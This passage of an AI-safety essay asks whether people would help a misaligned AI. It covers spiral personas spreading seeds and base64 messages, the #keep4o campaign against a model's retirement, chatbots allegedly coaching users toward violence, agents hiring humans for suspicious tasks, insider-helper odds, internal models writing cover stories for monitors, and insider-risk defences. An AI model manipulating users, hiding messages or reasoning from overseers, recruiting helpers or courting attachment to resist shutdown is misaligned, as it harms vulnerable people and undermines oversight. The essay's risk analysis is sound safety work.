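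Even people who thought an AI could feel might not want to free it. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how people should treat an AI that definitely had subjective experience, the public and researchers both gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and "computing rights", such as access to energy and the freedom to develop itself. Still, 49% of the public and 35% of researchers agreed with computing rights. Support for protecting such an AI's welfare was far lower than for protecting animals, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Most of the public (59%) also thought an AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than one without it.

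These answers make it unlikely that many Americans in 2024 wanted AI to take over, but people who have since spent two years talking to much better chatbots may feel differently.

### Spiral personas

In 2025 some chatbot users began posting online on behalf of AI characters they believed they had awakened. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) calls these characters "spiral personas" because many of them wrote about spirals. Lopez read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. The pattern barely existed before January 2025 and became much more common around the start of April. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, a warm and often flattering model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT.

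A typical user would announce that an AI had awakened, then post long manifestos that the AI had written. Many users went on to do one or more of these things for it:

- share "seeds", which are prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot
- save "spores", files describing a particular persona so that it could reappear in a new conversation or another company's model
- set up websites and discussion groups for the personas
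- campaign for AI rights.

This is real help, and users gave it freely, often for months. Some of it was meant to outlast the model, since many manifestos had the stated purpose of getting into the training data of future AIs. In one case two personas exchanged messages in base64, an encoding people can't read without converting it. The users passing them along presumably no longer knew what the messages said. Lopez decoded them and found they endorsed non-violence and the preservation of life, but the users would have passed along a worse message just as readily.

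The help also had little practical use. A spore contains a description of a character, not the model that plays it, so copying one doesn't let an AI run outside its developer's computers. Some personas wrote plans to replace human civilisation, which Lopez thought were very silly and not especially intended to be realistic.

Lopez gives no counts, so it is unclear how many people were involved or how they compare with other users. Lopez noticed that many had a history of heavy drug use, mental illness or an interest in mysticism, but people who post publicly about an awakened chatbot may differ from those who keep quiet. Only a few posted the conversations in which their persona first appeared. Those users had often begun by pasting in a seed found online, which looks like volunteering. In other cases, GPT-4o seems to have produced the persona without one. Lopez thinks the personas usually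 started the later projects, because most of the users did not seem the type to start them.

Lopez compares the personas to parasites because most of them reinforced their users' false beliefs and got the users to spread them. A commenter objected that the users might be acting out of kindness. If they thought a conscious being was in trouble, posting strange text on Reddit would be a natural way to help, and their behaviour would be "misguided altruism". The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it.

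Lopez agreed with the commenter that most users acted out of motives such as altruism and curiosity, but thought the personas had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Lopez argued that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host is happy to help. The commenter's point about motives matters more for predicting what the users would do next, since help that rests on a belief may end when the belief does. Lopez found that users who lost faith in their persona had most often caught it in a blatant lie.

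*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that a pattern of text is what spreads, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincere and gentle even if the pattern that produced it harmed people. The essay predicts that distinct strains will emerge, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on social media. It says that if the personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against the idea that they evolve like parasites.

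### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Roughly two-thirds did neither. These are percentages of posts, and only 381 accounts wrote those posts, an average of almost four each, so a few devoted users could have had a large effect on the results.

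Some users were intensely attached to GPT-4o. One wrote that the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Lai argues that because such users thought their companion existed only in that model, they could not move to a competitor and had to persuade OpenAI to bring it back.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of 150 posts, found emotional attachment or dependence in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

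When the protesters talked about rights, they usually meant their own. Lai's category for this language covered users' choice, consent and say in how the company was run. It appeared in 28% of the posts that complained of losing a choice and 15% of the others. One person wrote that choosing whom to talk to was a basic right. An angry customer can want a product back without believing it has interests, let alone being willing to commit a crime for it.

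The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. It said it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, a figure Lopez uses for 2025, that would still be 190,000 people. But most of GPT-4o's former users had moved on, much as most of the online volunteers for Ukraine did.

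The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on later models, because OpenAI said the users' feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. Lopez adds that future models will know the tactic works.

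A similar campaign might not keep a misaligned AI running for as long. OpenAI could give in because it had no reason to think six more months of GPT-4o would be disastrous. A company that had found evidence of a planned takeover would have a much better reason to refuse.

### Users who took up arms

At least two court cases concern people who armed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill and had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika. In December 2021 he told it that he was an assassin and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the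 chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted. But Chail was carrying out his own plan with the chatbot's help, rather than helping the chatbot.

The case of Jonathan Gavalas, if his family's account is accurate, comes closer to someone helping an AI. Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025, and the next year his family sued Google, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, contributed to his death. According to the lawsuit, as reported by Fortune (2026), he came to see Gemini as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. The ABA Journal reports a further allegation that Gemini convinced him he had been chosen to "free" it.

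The family alleges that on 29 September Gemini sent him to a storage site near the airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which was to become Gemini's body. He allegedly went in tactical gear, carrying knives. According to the Miami Herald, the lawsuit accuses Gemini of encouraging him to cause a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy the evidence. The companies and places Gemini named were real, but no truck arrived. These are the family's claims, not a court's findings.

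By his family's account, Gavalas was a recruit rather than a volunteer, and a deluded one. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports their claim that the chatbot adopted its persona without his asking and gave him missions that he followed. If true, the allegations show that a chatbot can lead a vulnerable person to take terrible risks on its behalf. They don't show that it had any real plan he could have advanced, and the robot he was waiting for did not exist.

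### Odd jobs for AI agents

People who help an AI for money don't need to love it or think it should take over from humans. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for jobs, including physical ones. Within two weeks it claimed to have 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries.

Far less work was available than half a million registrations might suggest. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February and found 303 tasks, with places for 12,049 workers. The median pay was $25 per worker. Workers had sent in tens of thousands of applications, but clients had filled fewer than 3% of the places. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent proof, but never received an acceptance or payment. Registering takes little effort,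 so the registrations mainly show that people were curious or wanted work.

Software posted 99 of the 303 tasks through the site's automated channels. A person can use the same channels, and an AI agent usually works for someone, so an AI did not necessarily decide to post them. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an agent that requested delivery of an item to a particular man in Barcelona at an exact time, apparently without human review. Krook quotes what seems to be the same listing, in which the agent asks for a cold Pepsi for "my human David". Another account, writing as if it were an AI, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." That listing received 31 applications.

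Other tasks were more troubling. Eight asked people to create online accounts in bulk, and four wanted someone to pose as another person professionally, such as in job interviews. An automated system posted seven tasks that asked workers to phone an organisation and report back to a computer. The median task drew 29 applications, but a request for help with one-time security codes drew 79 and one for bulk email accounts drew 87. These are selected examples, and some may have paid better than average, but they suggest that a fair number of people will overlook warning signs for a small fee.

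An AI could use that willingness without telling workers the purpose of their tasks. The site listed the client as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all those posted by software, so workers could not tell whether they were working for a person. Krook points out that an AI could split a crime into jobs that each look innocent. A worker who did not know about the crime would lack criminal intent, and so might not be guilty of anything. Hiring twenty such workers at the median rate would cost $500.

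But workers found this way are hired help, not volunteers as Aldrich Ames was. They offer their labour to anyone, and the client still has to find the right person, explain the task and pay. Krook notes that an agent also needs a user's payment details or login to hire through an ordinary freelance site. A misaligned AI would first have to get money, which is one thing it might want human helpers for.

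The site could also make misuse harder. When Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 tasks, the rules flagged 51 abusive tasks and only one harmless one. They had written the rules after labelling those same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new tasks, especially if clients learned to disguise their requests.

None of these people is known to have knowingly helped a hostile AI. The #keep4o campaigners wanted a product back, the users with spiral personas were looking after a character they believed in, and RentAHuman's workers were trying to earn money from whoever was paying. No AI known to be hostile had openly asked them for help, so we can't tell from their behaviour how many would have refused.

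## Whether volunteers would have the access and skill an AI needs

A willing helper is useful to a misaligned AI only if he can provide something it lacks. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o or signed up to RentAHuman could offer time, public advocacy or physical labour, but few of them could get into a data centre or change how a company trains its models.

### Six things people could provide

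The table lists what a misaligned AI might lack, and whether outsiders could supply it or only insiders at AI companies or in government.

| What the AI might lack | Outsiders | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | Could do most jobs in public places | Needed inside guarded buildings |
| Money and computing power | Could supply ordinary amounts | Needed for the largest computing clusters |
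| Legal standing | Almost any adult could supply it | Not needed |
| Public advocacy | Could supply it best, because numbers count | Would add credibility but draw attention to themselves |
| Privileged access | Could not supply it directly | Needed |
| Silence from those who notice | Seldom see anything to report | Needed from everyone who notices |

Krook points out that an AI agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving, carrying things and smelling whether food has gone off. The law treats an AI as software or property, so it might also need a person or company to own things for it. One reliable outsider could be enough for that, and additional ones would add little.

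A crowd is better suited to advocacy and providing money. The #keep4o campaign succeeded for a while with no known help from inside OpenAI. But if an AI needed one particular engineer to approve a change, many sympathisers who had never met that engineer would not be a substitute.

Silence is the hardest kind of help for a volunteer to provide, because he can't guarantee that his colleagues will also keep quiet. If ten employees notice a model behaving suspiciously and nine sympathise with it, the tenth can still report it. A sympathiser's silence would matter most if he were the only person checking that part of the model's work.

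### Models that only insiders can use

Insiders matter more if the most capable models never reach the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The public can't talk to an internal-only model, so unless it found a way to send messages out, its only potential volunteers would be the people who work with it.

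Keeping a model internal therefore cuts it off from nearly all the lonely, deluded or curious people who might offer to help it. The few people left have much better access, and may be able to give the model wider permissions or approve its work without checking it properly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

An internal model may also have useful access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) cites a company report in which Anthropic said it used an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A model used this heavily inside a company might need a human accomplice only for tasks its existing access didn't allow.

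The AI might not need much silence from employees either, because even those who don't sympathise with it can't report behaviour they don't notice. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

### Spies without a clearance

The distinction between insiders and outsiders is not always sharp. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, 29 (43%) held no security clearance at the time, compared with 18% of those who began before 1980. Part of the increase comes from the wider range of offences she counts. The table shows how these 29 people got their information or what kind they offered, and gives the same breakdown for all 62 in the full study who had no clearance.

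| Method or type of information | All 62 | The 29 since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an accomplice with access | 21 | 4 |
| Passed unclassified information | 16 | 11 |
| Remembered secrets from an earlier job | 10 | 4 |
| Stole classified information | 5 | 1 |
| Passed restricted but unclassified information | 5 | 5 |
| Falsely claimed to have access | 2 | 1 |
| Kept classified papers after losing access | 2 | 2 |
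| Used an accomplice's memory | 1 | 1 |

The 43% figure overstates how easy it was to obtain secrets from outside. Sixteen of the 29 passed information that wasn't classified, and one had nothing real to offer. Only 12 relied on accomplices, memory, theft or papers they had kept. In the full study, 34 of the 62 depended on someone with current or former official access, and in 12 of those cases the spy was the former insider.

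People without a clearance were also less likely to volunteer. By Herbig's list, 13 of the 29 volunteered (45%), compared with 26 of the other 37 people since 1990 whom she could classify as volunteers or recruits (70%). Someone with no secrets has less reason to think a foreign service would want him, but a recruiter may see a use for him that he hasn't thought of. The numbers are small, though, and the recruits include people the FBI approached in stings.

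Gwendolyn Myers shows how much an outsider can do with an insider's help. She worked in a bookstore and a bank and never had a clearance, but she and her husband, Kendall, spied for Cuba for about 30 years. A Cuban intelligence official recruited them both and told Kendall to look for a government job with access to secrets. Kendall eventually became an analyst at the State Department. He memorised documents or took notes, and she wrote up the information and sometimes passed it to a Cuban agent by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket. She made his spying safer and easier, but she depended on him for the secrets.

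Randy Jeffries had worked for only two months as a messenger at a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. The company had lied to government inspectors about its security, and workers tore classified pages into four and threw them into a dumpster in an alley. In December 1985 Jeffries took home a pile of pages he was supposed to destroy and offered it to the Soviets. He later told undercover FBI agents that he had already given the Soviets more than 40 pages as samples. The FBI arrested him within a week of his first approach to the Soviets.

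Former insiders sometimes had more valuable material. Brian Orr, the former Air Force laboratory engineer caught in an FBI sting, had kept technical data that could have let someone seriously disrupt or destroy the military's satellite system. Robert Hoffman, who had retired from the US Navy after 20 years, believed he was helping a Russian when he wrote down what he remembered about tracking submarines. His notes could have helped Russia follow American submarines undetected, but the supposed Russian was an FBI agent. Neither man's material reached a foreign government, so these cases show only what former insiders could have given away.

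John Yai, a businessman in Los Angeles, had no such access. For at least three years he sent North Korea publicly available information about government policy towards it, and his handlers paid him at least $18,000. He also tried to get a government job and to place other young Koreans in jobs with access to secrets. His handlers could presumably have found much of what he sent without him, so the plan to place people inside the government was potentially worth more to them.

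An AI company that worried only about its current research staff would overlook people like Myers, Jeffries and Orr. Contractors, people who have recently left and employees' partners may all have some access, or a way to get it. Counting them adds perhaps thousands of possible helpers, but still leaves out most of the public.

### One insider and 20,000 outsiders

Much depends on the few people with access. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 insiders have useful access to an AI, 2% of them sympathise with it, and 1% of those sympathisers would act. Only one insider would then help. At the same rates, 20,000 out of 100 million outsiders would act, but none of them would have access.

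If *N* is the number of people, *s* the share who sympathise and *a* the share of sympathisers who act, then

expected number of helpers = *N* × *s* × *a*

and, if people decide independently,

chance of at least one helper = 1 − (1 − *s* × *a*)ᴺ.

With 5,000 insiders, small changes in the rates determine whether an AI probably has no helper or almost certainly has at least one.

| Share of insiders who sympathise | Share of sympathisers who act | Expected helpers | Chance of at least one |
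|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2% | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 2% | 5% | 5 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10% | 1% | 5 | 99% |

The same changes matter far less to an AI that needs only outsiders than to one that needs an insider. Even if only 0.1% of sympathisers acted, rather than 1%, there would still be 2,000 volunteers, more than enough to find someone to sign a lease.

The share who act is harder to estimate. Researchers can ask employees whether they would like AI to replace humanity, but few would admit planning to help it, and many may not know what they would do until they had the chance.

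The record of espionage cases suggests that an estimate of one helper per 5,000 employees may be too high. At that rate, the 1.2 million top secret clearances active in 2015 would imply about 240 spies. Herbig found only 37 people known to have held a clearance of any level who began spying between 1990 and 2015, although others must have gone undetected. But helping an AI might not feel like treason. An employee who gave a model more freedom than company policy allowed might think he was only breaking an office rule.

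The calculation also assumes that every one of the 5,000 could provide what the AI needs. If only 100 of them could, the expected number of helpers falls from one to 0.02, so the chance that there is at least one is about one in 50. An AI that could use many different kinds of help would have better odds than one that needed a particular person's approval.

### Whether sympathy is more common inside

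Some evidence suggests that people who build AI are unusually open to being replaced by it. A Wall Street Journal essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes a conversation in which Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. The essay also quotes Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta AI researcher who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

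Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, said in the same essay that few people believe humans should make way for AI, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". In an interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, he said he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Both statements could be true, because someone who knows thousands of people in the industry could meet many who hold this view even if only 1% of the industry did. Lanier was describing his own conversations, so we can't use his remarks to estimate how common the view is.

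Other evidence suggests that insiders may be less sympathetic to AI than the public in some ways. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers were less willing than the public to grant computing rights to an AI that could feel. People who know how a chatbot works may be less likely to fall in love with it, even if they are more attracted to the idea that AI will surpass humanity. In Qureshi's summary of Jasmine Sun's interview, belief in AI as a worthy successor to humanity is only one of the industry's motives, alongside optimism about humanity's future and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass".

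Many insiders are also frightened of what they are building. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a public warning said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). If sympathisers and worried employees are both more common inside AI companies than outside, an AI seeking help there would be more likely to find a helper, but also more likely to be reported.

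A sympathiser at the top of a company might not need to break any rules. He could change company policy to loosen a model's restrictions and describe the change as good for business. Insider-risk programmes would be little use against him, because the people who run them would ultimately report to him.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is the best-known insider to take an AI's side. In June 2022 he told The Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot system the public could not yet use, was sentient. He published transcripts of his conversations with it and arranged for a lawyer to speak to it, which he said LaMDA had asked for. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. It dismissed him in July, saying his claims were unfounded and he had violated its data security policies.

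Lemoine's case shows that even a chatbot much weaker than today's can win the sympathy of someone with privileged access. But he used that access to argue in public for what he thought were LaMDA's interests, and he lost it as a result. There is no sign that LaMDA had a hidden plan or that he would have helped with one. An employee who quietly helped a misaligned AI would be more dangerous, and the public would be much less likely to hear about them.

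### Whether AI could coach its helpers

A capable AI might make up for its helpers' lack of skill by telling them what to do. Many of the volunteers investigators stopped at the first attempt were young and inexperienced, and some made mistakes that a competent adviser would have warned them about. An AI could also make minor access more valuable by helping someone recognise which of the things he saw were important. Jeffries, a messenger, took whatever happened to be in his pile.

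But coaching can't give a helper a position he doesn't have. In 2006 Jim Nicholson, a former CIA officer in prison for selling secrets to Russia, began teaching his son Nathan to be his go-between with the Russians. Jim had trained young CIA officers, so Nathan had a better teacher than most volunteers would. Over about the next two years, Nathan met Russian officers in several countries and collected $47,000. But all he could offer them was what his father remembered from the 1990s, and the FBI was following him and reading his emails. Nathan was arrested in 2009 and pleaded guilty.

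A helper without access could try to get a job that provides it. Kendall Myers did this on Cuba's instructions, but he took about seven years to get the State Department job that gave him a clearance. Companies replace AI models much faster than that, so a model might no longer be running by the time its helper had access. It might still plan that far ahead if it expected its successors to share its goals.

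Trust also takes time to build. Hoffman knew about submarine tracking because the Navy had relied on him for two decades. An AI could explain a technical procedure to a stranger in an afternoon, but it couldn't make the stranger's colleagues accept his judgement or let him work alone. As AI gets better at technical work, it may need less skill from its helpers, who would then be useful mainly for their position and the trust other people place in them.

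### What AI companies could borrow from insider-risk work

Employers that handle secrets already try to limit what any one person can do. Herbig describes a guide from Carnegie Mellon University that advises organisations to divide sensitive tasks between employees and give each person only the access they need. Suppose 100 people at an AI company could each give a model the help it needed. At the invented rate of one helper per 5,000 employees, there is about a 2% chance that at least one would help. If two had to act together, the chance would fall to about 0.02%, provided they decided independently.

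In practice, the two people might not act independently. Spies have often recruited their friends and relatives, and two colleagues who both think AI should succeed humanity may well know each other. The second person might also approve a request without reading it, particularly when a deadline is close. If employees treated the two-person rule as a formality, it would reduce the risk by much less than the calculation suggests.

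In a 2014 guide that Herbig summarises, Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to assume that people follow security rules. They cite guards at nuclear facilities who slept at their desks or propped doors open. They also warn that organisations with highly educated, carefully chosen staff tend to think that insider threats happen elsewhere. AI companies have such staff, many of whom joined because they believed in the company's mission.

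Departures need particular care. Orr and John Charlton, the Lockheed engineer, both took classified material with them when they left their jobs. An AI company can promptly cut off a departing employee's access and check what he has copied, but it can't remove what he remembers. The company can also limit what its own models may do inside its systems, which protects it against a misaligned model whether or not anyone sympathises with the model.

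Watching employees more closely would reduce their privacy. Herbig describes research in which Shaw and colleagues analysed archived emails for signs of anger and insider risk. Such a system might flag an employee on the critical path towards sabotage, but it might also flag one who was furious because he thought the company was ignoring a dangerous model. Their records could look very similar, since both might quarrel with managers, break confidentiality rules and talk to outsiders.

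AI companies have reason to protect angry employees who try to warn them. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profits before safety, and they could hardly have said so publicly without risking their jobs. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Kim alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety problems with its chatbot. The claim is unproven, but employees who believe it may keep their own concerns to themselves, and their silence would help a misaligned AI even though they have no sympathy for it.

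Screening employees for their beliefs would be a poor way to avoid this. In the invented example, 100 of the 5,000 insiders sympathise with the AI and only one acts, so dismissing all the sympathisers would punish 99 people who had done nothing and teach the remaining employees to hide their views. A rule that two people must approve any sensitive change applies to everyone, whatever they think about AI, and doesn't require reading their emails. But it slows work down, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to make exceptions for the people it trusts most.
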